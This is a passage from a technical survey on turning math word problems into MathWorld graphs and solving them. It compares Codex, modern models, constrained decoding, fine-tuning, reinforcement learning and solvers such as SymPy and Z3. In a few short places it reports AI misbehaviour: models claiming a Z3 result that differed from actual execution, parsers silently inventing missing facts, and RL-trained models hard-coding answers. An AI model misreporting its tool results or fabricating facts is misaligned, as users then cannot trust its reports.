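Opedal and colleagues tested the procedure on 18 January 2023 with Codex as the parser. The prompt contained 50 hand-picked examples from MAWPS and ASDiv-A. Each example gave a sentence and its logical form, along with the previous sentence and its logical form. The input therefore departed from the formula by including Codex's logical form for the previous sentence and omitting all sentences before that one.

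| | MAWPS | ASDiv-A | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the test set | 79 | 83 | 44 |
| Complete graphs | 50.7% | 43.3% | 33.3% |
| Right answers | 33.8% | 26.9% | 11.1% |
| Right answers among complete graphs | 67% | 62% | 33% |
| Weak smatch | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Strong smatch | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The procedure failed either by producing a graph the solver could not finish or by giving a wrong answer. On MAWPS, about half the graphs were incomplete, because they had no reference variable or their equations did not determine it. The solver returned nothing for these, so a user would know that the parse had failed. Of the graphs the solver could finish, about two thirds gave the right answer, and the rest gave a wrong number with no warning. On SVAMP, the solver finished only a third of the graphs, and two thirds of those answers were wrong. The SVAMP test set is small, and the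 11.1 per cent answered correctly is only about five problems.

Many of the wrong answers came from logical forms that were nearly right. For instance, Codex sometimes swapped the sender and recipient of a transfer. The order of the slots may have contributed to this, since the sender comes first in "Alice gives 3 apples to Bob" but the recipient comes first in the transfer predicate. With the names swapped, Alice ends up with 10 apples and Bob with 1.

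Codex did best on problems with transfers and rates, and worst on those with part-whole relations. Opedal and colleagues expected this, because texts often leave part-whole relations unstated, as in the problem about tables, chairs and furniture.

The smatch scores are well below the 0.97 and 0.91 agreement between the human annotators. Even a mostly correct graph often gives the wrong answer. On MAWPS, the average graph scored 0.76, but only a third of the answers were right. Problems in that test set have about three clauses. If a parser got each clause right 70 per cent of the time, independently, it would get all three right 34 per cent of the time, which is close to Codex's answer accuracy. At 97 per cent per clause, the same calculation gives 91 per cent for three clauses and 74 per cent for ten. The calculation is rough, because an error in an irrelevant clause doesn't change the answer,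 but it explains why longer problems need a much better parser.

On SVAMP, strong smatch fell much further than weak smatch, so Codex got many names, numbers and attributes wrong even where the shape of the graph was right. The prompt contained no examples from SVAMP, which may explain part of the drop.

Opedal and colleagues also prompted GPT-3 directly with the problems from all three test sets. It got 69.4 per cent right with no worked example in the prompt and 70.8 per cent with one. Parsing the problems into graphs scored about 26 per cent, averaged across the test sets and weighted by their size.

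The comparison is loose because both the models and the prompts differed. Opedal and colleagues report that Codex also did poorly when answering directly, so part of the gap comes from the choice of model. GPT-3 was given each problem whole and answered in ordinary text, while Codex had to learn an unfamiliar notation from 50 examples and apply it with very little context. The result shows that parsing problems into graphs was far from competitive in early 2023, but it does not show how much of the gap is due to the graph itself.

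A related test in the same work suggests that the graphs' content was useful. Opedal and colleagues turned facts from the hand-made graphs into short questions with answers and inserted two of these into each problem, right after the sentences they came from. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3's score rose from 70.8 to 78.6 per cent. But people had made those graphs, so the gain depended on parses that Codex could not produce.

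No later work appears to have tested a new parser on MathWorld, so the only scores for this notation are from 2023 and come from a model several generations old.

### Prompting a current model

The closest later evidence comes from *Generating Pedagogically Meaningful Visuals for Math Word Problems* (Wang, Rutkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a project to illustrate word problems for primary schools. It used language models to translate whole problems into a notation with containers much like MathWorld's. The main difference is that the parser chooses the operations. For Will's toys, it would write a division with a subtraction inside it, so the notation is closer to an expression tree with labelled quantities.

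Wang and colleagues tested 257 problems for grades 1 to 3 from ASDiv. They counted a parse as a match if its operations and quantities were exactly those of the reference, without checking names. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, matched 91 per cent of the references from a prompt alone, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash matched 73 per cent. The problems are among the easiest in use. Another OpenAI model, o1-mini, had drafted the references before two researchers checked them, which may have favoured o3-mini. Even so, recent models are clearly much better at writing containers than Codex was, and the models of late 2026 are stronger still. A prompt with a few dozen examples is now a sensible first attempt at a parser, and it needs no other training data.

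### Constraining the output

A developer can also make malformed lines impossible, so that the program that builds the graph has nothing to discard. In grammar-constrained decoding, a program stops the model from writing any token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the grammar. For MathWorld, the grammar would allow only the six predicates, each with the right number of slots. It could also limit quantities to numbers that appear in the problem.

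The method can lower accuracy if the grammar is too narrow. In *Beam Search, Self-Consistency, and the Limits of Inference-Time Scaling*, Chermsirivatana and MacCormick (2026) had small Qwen2.5 models translate 1,034 questions into SQL, a database query language. The grammar raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 32.6 to 35.1 per cent, but lowered that of a 3-billion-parameter model from 47.7 to 44.5 per cent and that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 64.3 to 60.0 per cent.

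Chermsirivatana and MacCormick traced the losses to valid SQL that their grammar did not include, such as the test that a value is not empty. When a model started to write one of these constructions, the grammar forced it to write something else. With the largest model, the constraint corrected 28 queries and broke 73. Stronger models already wrote valid SQL most of the time, so the grammar had little to correct, but the constructions missing from it still caused errors.

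MathWorld's notation is small enough for a developer to write a complete grammar, which should avoid that problem. The notation is also unfamiliar to language models, and *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) found that constraints helped most with a smaller model and with an unfamiliar formal language. In most cases, though, some of the output was still malformed.

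But a grammar only controls form, so it still allows a transfer with the sender and recipient swapped, or a reversed comparison. Constraints can even make the meaning less accurate if they push a model away from what it would otherwise write. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, trained models further to adapt them to a grammar. On three language tasks outside arithmetic, this improved results by an average of 9.8 points over applying the same constraints without the training.

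### Training a parser

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task, here pairs of texts and graphs. It helps small models most. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, matched 3 per cent of the references before fine-tuning and 81 per cent after. The training data was 80 per cent of a collection of 1,268 problems.

The fine-tuned model's output was also closer to the references in wording and layout than o3-mini's, needing an average of 2.5 edits per tree against 2.9. But o3-mini got the operations and quantities right more often. Fine-tuning seems to have been especially good at teaching the conventions of the notation, such as what to call things. Those conventions matter in MathWorld because the program matches containers by name. MathWorld has a similar amount of data, with 813 training problems and 2,551 logical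 forms. Al Nazi and colleagues also trained models to write the computation graphs in DAGGER, focusing mainly on distractors.

Drawing graphs by hand is slow, but reinforcement learning can train a model without them, using the many available collections of problems with known answers. The model writes several candidate programs for each problem, an interpreter runs them, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that gave the right answer.

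Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, did this with a 3-billion-parameter model and 1,750 problems from GSM8K. The best version got 90 per cent of held-out problems right when it could make up to 20 attempts per problem, stopping at the first program that returned a number. The best version trained on worked programs got 79 per cent right.

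When the training reward depended mainly on the right answer, the model tended to reason in ordinary prose and leave Prolog with only the last calculation. The parser was then doing the solver's job, and the final program gave a reader almost nothing to check.

Mellgren and colleagues counted the programs that defined at least one predicate besides the one that returns the answer and contained at least one arithmetic constraint. When the prompt required a named fact for every number, 49.6 per cent of programs met both criteria under the basic reward, and 94.7 per cent did under a reward that also covered program structure and penalised hard-coded answers. Accuracy was lower with the second reward, so the developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a readable program.

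Another problem with training a MathWorld parser on answers is that it would reward an unfaithful graph whenever the graph happened to give the right answer.

Work outside arithmetic combines rewards in similar ways. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) gives a small reward for the required format and the main reward only if the complete model leads the solver to the right result. *SAT-RL* (2026) trains models on logic problems. It picks one of five solvers at random for each problem and adds 0.1 to the reward if the last piece of code runs and uses that solver. Neither the required format nor running code guarantees that the formal version means the same as the text.

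### A small dedicated graph parser

All of these options use a language model that writes the graph as text, one token at a time, which may take thousands of steps for a large graph. A graph-based parser needs only one pass over the text. It turns each word into a list of numbers, scores how likely each pair of words is to be connected and by which relation, and then selects the best set of connections.

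Gajo, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Underperform Graph-Based Parsers on Supervised Relation Extraction for Complex Graphs*, compared a graph-based parser with four language models on relation extraction, the task of finding which things in a text are connected and how. The parser had 124 million parameters, of which they trained at most 14 million. They fine-tuned the language models, which had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, on the same data. None of the six datasets contains word problems.

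| Dataset | Average relations per text | Best language model (F-score) | Graph-based parser (F-score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL04 (news) | 1.4 | 0.717 | 0.668 |
| ADE (drug side effects) | 1.6 | 0.836 | 0.697 |
| SciERC (scientific texts) | 2.4 | 0.444 | 0.351 |
| enEWT (grammar of web texts) | 17.8 | 0.851 | 0.865 |
| SciDTB (scientific abstracts) | 23.4 | 0.886 | 0.918 |
| ERFGC (recipes) | 49.2 | 0.606 | 0.713 |

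The language models did better on texts with few relations, but the small parser overtook them at an average of about 18 relations per text. Gajo and colleagues suggest that the brackets, labels and other formatting in a written-out graph make it harder for a language model to keep track of the relevant words, but they did not test this directly.

The recipes are the strongest evidence for the small parser. Its lead on enEWT is slight, and on both enEWT and SciDTB it received the correct part-of-speech tags as input. On the recipes it led by more than 10 points without those tags and with only 242 training texts. The study used open models of up to 70 billion parameters, so the crossover point could differ for the strongest current models.

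School word problems are mostly at the other end of the table. MathWorld's problems average about three clauses, and even the difficult sentence about the teacher's candies has only 6 relations. A dedicated parser might be worth building for much longer texts, or where speed and cost matter more than a few points of accuracy.

It would also need changes before it could produce MathWorld graphs. The design connects words in the text, but many containers don't correspond to any word. For example, when 4 tennis players join the friend group, the graph needs a new container for the resulting 7 players, and no word in the sentence represents it.

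## Computing the answer from the graph

Whichever kind of parser writes the graph, MathWorld's solver takes its equations and works backwards from the reference variable.

### The recursive solver

The solver starts with a target, which is the reference variable, and an empty list of used equations. As Opedal and colleagues describe it, the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect every equation that contains the target, except those on the used list.
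2. Sort them by number of unknowns and start with the one that has the fewest.
3. If the equation has only one unknown, that unknown must be the target. Solve for it and return the number.
4. If it has more, add the equation to the used list and run the whole procedure on each of its other unknowns.
5. Put the resulting numbers into the equation and solve for the target.

In the school cafeteria problem (14 apples, 13 used, 49 bought), the graph gives 14 − 13 = x1 and x1 + 49 = x2, and the target is x2. Only the second equation contains x2, and it has two unknowns, so the solver adds it to the used list and makes x1 the target. The only unused equation containing x1 is 14 − 13 = x1, so x1 is 1. The solver then substitutes 1 for x1 in the second equation and gets x2 = 1 + 49 = 50.

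The printed pseudo-code differs from this description in step 4, where it runs the procedure on the original target again. On the cafeteria problem, it would search for another equation containing x2, find none and return nothing, so a reimplementation should follow the description here.

The used list prevents endless loops. In the friend group problem, for example, the misnamed tennis players left 5 + x3 = x2 as the only equation for either unknown, so the solver needs each unknown to find the other. It stops when it returns to this equation, which is already on the list.

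### Chickens and rabbits

A classic puzzle counts 35 heads and 94 legs among some chickens and rabbits, and asks how many there are of each. With x chickens and y rabbits, the equations are:

- x + y = 35
- 2x + 4y = 94

A MathWorld graph would also have containers for the chickens' legs and the rabbits' legs, but its equations reduce to these two.

Suppose the target is x. Both equations have two unknowns, so the solver takes the first, adds it to the used list and makes y the target. The only unused equation containing y is the second, which also contains x. The solver adds that one to the list too and makes x the target again, but now it has no unused equations left. Starting with the second equation fails for the same reason.

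The recursion fails because it passes only numbers from one step to the next. The first equation gives y only as the expression 35 − x, and step 5 requires a number. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for systems of linear equations, combines whole equations instead. Subtracting twice the first equation from the second removes x and leaves 2y = 24, so there are 12 rabbits and 23 chickens.

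Opedal and colleagues accept this limit because the problems they consider can be solved one unknown at a time. They chose recursion for speed. For n equations in n unknowns, they put its running time at no worse than n², compared with n³ for Gaussian elimination. School problems have so few equations that the difference hardly matters.

The limit matters more on other test sets. The problem about Mario and Luigi's 10 years of soccer also has two equations that the solver would need to combine. Ye and colleagues searched all of GSM8K for written solutions with phrases such as "let x be" and found 547. They checked a tenth of these by hand, and about 80 per cent used a system of equations. That suggests roughly 5 per cent of GSM8K solutions use one, although some of those systems may be solvable one unknown at a time.

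### Choosing a solver

Recursion can also succeed where Gaussian elimination fails. Suppose a problem asks how many pencils go in each box when a shop packs 96 pencils equally into 7 red boxes and 5 blue boxes. The graph gives 7 + 5 = x1 for the boxes and 96 / x2 = x1 for the rate. The second equation is not linear, because clearing the division leaves a product of two unknowns. The recursive solver finds x1 = 12 and then x2 = 8.

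| Solver | Chickens and rabbits | Pencils per box | Equations that conflict | "At most 40 people" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive solver | No answer | 8 | May return a number anyway | No |
| Gaussian elimination | 23 and 12 | No answer | Detects the conflict | No |
| SymPy | 23 and 12 | 8 | Detects the conflict | In simple cases |
| Z3 | 23 and 12 | 8 | Detects the conflict | Yes |
| Python interpreter | Only if the parser rearranges the equations | Only if the parser rearranges the equations | May return a number anyway | Only as a test in the program |

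SymPy is a free Python library for algebra. He-Yueya and colleagues used it to solve the equations that Codex wrote. SymPy solves both example problems, which makes it the simplest replacement for the recursive solver.

Z3, a program from Microsoft, is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver. It takes a set of conditions and looks for values that make all of them true. The conditions can include inequalities, "and", "or", and requirements that quantities be whole numbers. Z3 can become slow when unknowns are multiplied together or when conditions begin with "for every", but neither is likely to be a problem in a short arithmetic story. Some other logic programs are less suitable. For example, *A Closer Look at Logical Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) notes that the theorem prover Prover9 cannot solve many mathematical problems.

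An SMT solver such as Z3 normally stops at the first set of values that works, though there may be others. In an example from *SAT-RL*, a factory packs exactly 50 widgets into x boxes of 4 and y boxes of 6. The equation 4x + 6y = 50 has four whole-number solutions for (x, y): (2, 7), (5, 5), (8, 3) and (11, 1). If the question were how many boxes of 4 the factory used, Z3 might return 2, 5, 8 or 11. Z3 can be run again with the first answer ruled out, and if it finds no solution, the first answer was the only one.

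*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes another approach, which tests candidate values one by one and keeps those that fit the conditions. This works for a short range of whole numbers but not for a quantity that could be any real number. For arithmetic, He and Wang therefore used SymPy and a Prolog library that solves equations over the real numbers.

A Python interpreter can compute (94 − 2 × 35) / 2 = 12 rabbits, but only after the parser has derived that formula.

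With MathWorld, a developer can change the solver without retraining the parser, because an ordinary program produces the equations from the graph. This is an advantage over asking a language model to write code for a solver directly. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, Claude wrote the best Z3 code of the models tested, but about a quarter of its programs had errors.

### What the solver guarantees

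When the solver returns a number, every set of values that satisfies the graph's equations is guaranteed to give the reference variable that number. The calculation does not show that the graph itself follows from the text. Ye and colleagues make the same qualification about Z3, whose answers are correct "with respect to the parsed specification".

The guarantee also depends on actually running the solver. *Know Your Limits* reports that language models sometimes presented a verdict as Z3's output when running the code gave a different one.

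In 2023, Ye and colleagues tested how much this guarantee improved accuracy by having Codex solve the equations it had written. On GSM8K, the score was 72 per cent when Z3 solved the equations, 63 per cent when Codex solved them in writing, and 24 per cent when Codex had to answer at once. In one written solution, Codex calculated 22 × 4 − 3 as 87 instead of 85. He-Yueya and colleagues found a similar drop, from 69.4 to 22.4 per cent, when they replaced SymPy with an immediate answer from Codex. Most of that drop probably came from the missing working, and the solver itself probably added closer to 9 points, the difference between 72 and 63 in the first study. The gap should be smaller for current models, which make far fewer arithmetic errors.

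Three of Codex's misreadings from the same experiments show which errors a solver can catch.

The first is about a dog that is 30 inches long overall, with a tail half the length of its body and a head one sixth the length of its body, which makes the tail 9 inches. Codex took both fractions from the overall length, so the tail was 15 inches and the head 5. It also wrote that the tail and head add up to 30, leaving out the body. Z3 reported that these equations have no solution. MathWorld's recursive solver would have returned 15, because it stops at the first equation that gives the target a value. The guarantee technically holds, since no set of values satisfies conflicting equations, but the answer is worthless. A simple safeguard is to solve for every unknown and check the values in all the equations. *SymCode* (2025) includes a check like this in its instructions to the language model.

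In the second problem, Martin rings a small bell "4 times more than 1/3 as often" as a big one, and rings the two 52 times in total. Codex multiplied by 4 instead of adding 4, and Z3 returned about 22.3 rings of the big bell instead of 36. This time the equations are consistent, but the number of rings must be whole. If the specification had required that, Z3 would have found no solution. *SymCode* asks for such restrictions, and *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* suggests requiring ages to be positive.

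In the third, Jonathan needs 2 more toys to have five times as many as James, who has 80. The right answer is 398, but Codex's equations gave 400. Since 400 is a positive whole number and satisfies every equation, only a comparison with the text would reveal the mistake.

### When the solver returns nothing

The solver cannot compute an answer when the graph has no reference variable or has too few equations, but the two problems need different repairs.

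If the reference variable is missing, the parser probably mishandled the question. It may have written a malformed line, which the program then discarded, or a line that matches no unknown in the graph. The rest of the graph may be fine, so parsing the question again is a sensible first step.

There can be too few equations because the text doesn't contain enough information, because it relies on something unstated, such as tables and chairs being furniture, or because the parser lost a fact. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, three numbers add up to 500, the first is 200, and the second is twice the third. Codex defined a total but never set it to 500, so the third number could be anything. A program could find this error by looking for numbers in the text that are missing from the equations.

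The recursive solver also returns nothing for the chickens and rabbits problem, even though the graph is complete. Gaussian elimination can tell this case from an incomplete graph by checking whether the equations determine the target. This difference matters more than speed when choosing between the two methods.

Returning no answer is useful because a wrong number looks just like a right one. When Ye and colleagues compared programs with specifications, the Python programs gave no answer only if they failed to run, while Z3 could also give no answer because a specification was contradictory or ambiguous.

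| | GSM8K, Python | GSM8K, Z3 | Equation problems, Python | Equation problems, Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 72.7% | 71.8% | 43.3% | 69.4% |
| Wrong | 25.7% | 21.2% | 52.5% | 20.6% |
| No answer | 1.6% | 7.0% | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| Right among those answered | 73.8% | 77.2% | 45.2% | 77.1% |

On GSM8K, a number from Z3 was more likely to be right than one from Python. Among the problems that Codex failed to solve, Z3 gave no answer in a quarter of cases, compared with only 6 per cent for Python. Z3 returned a wrong number in the other three quarters, so getting an answer is only modest evidence that the parse was right. On the equation problems, most of Z3's lead came from Codex writing better specifications.

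When a parse yields no answer, the system can parse the text again, ask the user or prompt a language model directly. It can also parse each problem many times and take the most common answer, ignoring failed parses. With 40 attempts per problem, Z3 overtook Python on GSM8K, scoring 84.8 per cent against 82.4 per cent.

Language models can learn to hold back too. *SAT-RL* rewards a right answer with 1 point and "I don't know" with 0, and takes off slightly more than 1 point for a wrong answer, so a guess pays only if it is more likely right than wrong. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, removed or altered a necessary fact in word problems and graded the responses on a finer scale:

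| Response to a problem with a missing fact | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks for the fact | 1.0 |
| Gives the answer as a formula containing the unknown | 0.6 |
| Declines to answer | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 |
| Silently invents the fact | −1.0 |

Reinforcement learning on ordinary, answerable problems lowered the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 22.8 to 8.7 on a test of 274 unanswerable problems. Training that included graded rewards raised it to 51.7, but the model scored about 2 points lower on GSM8K than it did with the ordinary training. The model still has to recognize missing information in each problem, whereas a solver like Z3 can detect every case in which the equations don't determine the answer. The solver's check only helps if the parser doesn't fill in the missing information itself. *Know Your Limits* found that models translating legal texts added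 assumptions with no basis in the source. If a word-problem parser similarly invented a missing price, the solver would receive a complete graph and wouldn't detect that the price was missing from the problem.

When a problem lacks the information for a numerical answer, a solver can still return a formula or explain what is missing. In the transfer version of James's carrot sticks, he starts with an unknown number, eats 22 and then 15, and has x left. Elimination gives the starting number as 37 + x, the kind of formula that Tong and colleagues rank above declining to answer. *Soohak* (2026), a test of research-level mathematics, gives a model credit on a flawed question only if the model identifies that the question has no definite answer as written. MathWorld's solver could meet that standard by reporting which unknown it could not find and the sentence that introduced it.

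## Comparing accuracy with direct prompting

A solver does not miscalculate, so parsing a problem and passing the result to a solver should be more accurate than direct prompting whenever arithmetic is the model's weak point. In published results, the solver approach ranges from much better than direct prompting to clearly worse. Much of this variation is due to changes in the models, and some is due to uneven comparisons.

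### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison should use the same model for both methods. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had Codex write Python programs for word problems and ran them in an interpreter. The abstract reports a lead of 15 percentage points on GSM8K over PaLM-540B, a Google model that answered with a chain of thought. When Codex wrote the chain of thought instead, the lead was 6.4 points (72.0 against 65.6 per cent), so more than half of the 15-point lead came from the change of model. Opedal and colleagues' early test of MathWorld also used different models, comparing Codex with GPT-3.

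A fair comparison also requires equal effort on the prompts for each method. He-Yueya and colleagues used Codex throughout, but equations' lead over chain of thought on GSM8K depends on which of their prompts are compared.

| Prompt | Equations and solver | Chain of thought | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight examples from earlier work | 64.7% | 62.5% | 2.2 points |
| Three new examples | 66.0% | 58.9% | 7.1 points |
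| Three new examples, plus written principles for the equations only | 69.4% | 58.9% | 10.5 points |

The new examples were designed to illustrate declarative, step-by-step thinking, and chain of thought did worse with them. When each method uses its best prompt, parsing into an explicit model leads chain of thought by 6.9 points.

The number of attempts also affects the comparison. When Gao and colleagues let Codex try each problem 40 times and took the most common answer, programs scored 80.4 per cent and chains of thought 78.0, so the programs' lead shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4. If the methods get unequal numbers of retries, the formal method usually benefits, because a system can send a crashed program's error message back to the model and request a new program. A chain of thought that ends in the wrong number produces no such signal. A fair test would give direct prompting the same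 number of attempts, for example in a majority vote.

Programs that fail to run should count as wrong answers, because excluding them can inflate accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case. When a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote Python for GSM8K, only 21.3 per cent of its programs ran, and it got 17.1 per cent of the problems right. Counting only the programs that ran would have raised its score to 80 per cent. A real system could fall back on direct prompting when a program fails, but its score would then measure the two methods combined.

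Researchers should also report how many tokens each method used. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it produces a program or an answer, and every retry adds more. Without the counts, a reader can't tell whether a higher score came from the formal language or from extra computation.

### How well direct prompting does now

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 the best models scored about 95 per cent on GSM8K, and some developers had stopped reporting scores on it because they considered it saturated. Some of the remaining errors were due to faulty questions. But when Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up 15 older test sets, the best models still failed on some elementary word problems, and on most of the sets no model answered every question correctly.

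*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary tasks without tools such as code execution. The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. More than half of the tasks include an image and only 12 test general arithmetic, so the exam doesn't measure word-problem accuracy directly. The scores probably understate these models' accuracy on school word problems, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had failed in earlier trials, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

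The same models were less reliable over repeated use. Kelly and colleagues grouped the tasks into families of four close variants, ran every variant several times, and estimated how often a model would get all four variants right four times in a row, for 16 correct answers in total. The average for the top five models was 85.8 per cent. A deterministic solver would not fully fix this, because a language model still writes the graph and may write a different one each time.

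High scores on direct prompting leave little room for a pipeline to improve on them. Suppose a model interprets a problem correctly with probability r when it answers directly, and then calculates correctly with probability c. Its accuracy is roughly r × c. If its parse of the same problem is correct with probability p, the pipeline's accuracy is roughly p, because the solver adds no errors. The pipeline is more accurate only if:

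p > r × c

Even a mediocre parser can beat direct prompting when c is low. When c is close to 1, the model has to parse problems more accurately than it reads them, even though parsing requires the same reading and adds an unfamiliar notation. If direct prompting scores 97 per cent, the pipeline can gain at most 3 percentage points. To match that score, it would have to parse each clause correctly about 99 per cent of the time in a three-clause problem and about 99.7 per cent of the time in a ten-clause one.

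For a strong model and ordinary school problems, accuracy alone is no longer a good reason to build a parsing pipeline. A pipeline is easier to justify where calculation is still difficult. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that arithmetic errors on GSM8K-style problems increased steadily as the numbers grew. *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?* (January 2026) reported that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 100 per cent on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, but still described precise iterative calculation as a challenge for current models. Few word problems require such calculation, which repeats a step many times to approach an answer.

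### Why programs and equations won in 2022 and 2023

The language models of 2022 often made arithmetic mistakes. Gao and colleagues showed this by replacing one number in each GSM8K problem with a random whole number of up to seven digits, creating the GSM-Hard test set. Codex's accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting fell from 65.6 per cent on GSM8K to 23.1 per cent on GSM-Hard. When Codex instead wrote programs for an interpreter to run, its accuracy fell only from 72.0 to 61.2 per cent.

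The comparison covered 25 pairs of chains of thought, each with one for the original numbers and one for the larger ones. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 pairs, so the model had planned the solution in the same way and failed at the arithmetic. The programs' score also dropped, even though an interpreter adds seven-digit numbers as easily as single digits, so something besides calculation also became harder.

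Some failures came from misreading the problem rather than from arithmetic. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. The chain of thought subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them, so it ended with 200 − 132 − 6 = 62 rather than 74. A program or graph based on the same misreading would also return 62.

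Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. They reported an average gain of around 12 per cent over chain of thought across five sets of word problems and three sets of financial questions.

On He-Yueya and colleagues' textbook problems, programs beat chain of thought by about 8 points (56.2 against 47.9 per cent), and equations beat programs by another 20. Reliable calculation therefore improved accuracy less there than leaving the planning to a solver. He-Yueya and colleagues also note that earlier attempts to add a calculator to chain of thought generally gained less than 5 per cent on GSM8K.

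### Equations checked against an estimate

Piehl, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Math Word Problems Using Estimation Verification and Equation Generation*, added a check that many teachers recommend to children, which is to compare the answer with a rough estimate. Their method, EVoSS, works as follows:

1. The model breaks the problem into simple statements and a question.
2. It writes equations from these, and SymPy solves them. If SymPy reports an error, the model gets a hint and tries again, up to a maximum of three attempts.
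3. In a separate prompt, the model estimates the answer without solving the problem exactly.
4. If the estimate is within 40 or 50 per cent of SymPy's answer, depending on the test set, SymPy's answer stands. If not, the model answers the original problem directly with the estimate as a hint, and the method accepts a number once it has appeared twice.

This would catch some of the parsing errors that a solver cannot. If a reversed transfer gave Will 32.5 toys, an estimate of about 10 would reveal the mistake. But a rough estimate would miss an answer of 400 toys for Jonathan when the correct number is 398.

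The following scores are all for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. I3C is a prompting method that tells the model to identify and ignore irrelevant conditions. ALGEBRA is He-Yueya and colleagues' set of textbook problems.

| Method | GSM8K | SVAMP | ALGEBRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 77.8% | 80.6% | 65.3% |
| Chain of thought without examples | 78.6% | 82.7% | 82.8% |
| I3C | 84.3% | 85.8% | 89.2% |
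| Equations and SymPy, no estimate | 69.9% | 80.8% | 79.7% |
| Equations and SymPy, best of five by vote | 75.1% | 86.6% | 90.0% |
| EVoSS | 82.2% | 89.4% | 92.8% |

EVoSS did best on two of the three sets but did worse than I3C on GSM8K. Piehl and colleagues present this as a success for equations checked by estimates, but without the estimate, equations and a solver did worse than a plain chain of thought on every set (fourth row). On ALGEBRA in 2023, Codex scored 28 points lower with chain of thought than with equations, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 3 points higher with chain of thought than with Piehl and colleagues' version of the equation method.

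The estimate raised the scores by 9 to 13 points, partly by sending doubtful problems back to direct prompting. EVoSS therefore mixes the two methods, so its score doesn't show that the formal one is better. It also makes several calls to the model for each problem, while the chain-of-thought baseline makes one.

Piehl and colleagues also used the test problems to tune EVoSS's temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Of the three values they tried, the middle one gave the 92.8 per cent on ALGEBRA. The other two gave 88.3 and 88.7 per cent, slightly below I3C.

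A less obvious benefit of a solver is that it can expose a misreading that an arithmetic mistake would hide. In one example, a monthly rail pass is "1.2 times cheaper" than a bundle of day passes, the bundle costs 10 dollars more, and the task is to find the price M of the monthly pass. The intended answer is 50 dollars. The chain of thought applied the factor to the wrong price and wrote M = 1.2(M + 10). This equation gives M = −60, but the model lost the minus sign and answered 60 dollars. A solver would have returned −60, and a negative price is an obvious sign that the problem was parsed incorrectly.

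The biggest gap was on 300 trigonometry problems that Piehl and colleagues wrote themselves. EVoSS solved 65.5 per cent of them, and the direct methods solved between 4 and 17 per cent. In one problem, a forester stands 150 feet from a tree and measures an angle of 40 degrees to the top. The expected height is 125.865 feet, and the grading allowed an error of 0.001. The model's own estimate of 125 feet shows that it used the right method, but the answer would have been marked wrong. Much of the gap probably comes from needing precise values of trigonometric functions, which any calculator could supply.

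Piehl and colleagues acknowledge that better models may make such methods less useful.

### The same problems in four formats

Jiang and colleagues compared answers in ordinary text with three kinds of code on 66 tasks, most of which test logic or language, though GSM8K is included. The code was either a Python program, code for Z3, or code for a constraint library, which searches a list of possible values for each unknown. The prompts contained no worked examples. Models could revise their code up to three times but could not revise their text answers, which gave code an advantage.

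| GSM8K accuracy | Text | Python | Z3 | Constraint library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 96.4% | 96.7% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 94.6% | 89.3% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.0% | 17.1% | 81.1% | 58.9% |

QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, did best in Python, but its lead was only 0.3 points, or about 4 of the 1,319 problems, which is effectively a tie. GPT-4o did best in text, and the small Qwen model was clearly less accurate in every formal language than in text.

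More than 98 per cent of GPT-4o's programs ran in each of the three languages, so most of its failures with Z3 and the constraint library were wrong answers rather than crashes. GPT-4o could have misread the problem or made a mistake in expressing it as code, and the scores do not distinguish between the two.

The gaps are wider on MATH, a set of competition problems, most of which don't describe a situation like word problems do. QwQ-32B scored 96.5 per cent in text, 93.1 in Python and 70.7 in Z3. GPT-4o scored 81.3, 69.3 and 57.9. About 12 per cent of QwQ-32B's Z3 programs failed to run, which accounts for less than half of the problems it missed in Z3. These results show that Z3 suits some kinds of mathematics poorly, but they are weak evidence about stories with containers and transfers.

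Jiang and colleagues point out that their GSM8K result contradicts the earlier findings of He-Yueya and colleagues and of Ye and colleagues. They suggest that the earlier studies optimised their methods for mathematics, and that newer models were trained on a lot of mathematical reasoning in ordinary language. The second explanation fits the rise in text scores since 2022. The lack of worked examples may also have hurt the declarative formats, since He and Wang found that a single example could raise Prolog scores considerably.

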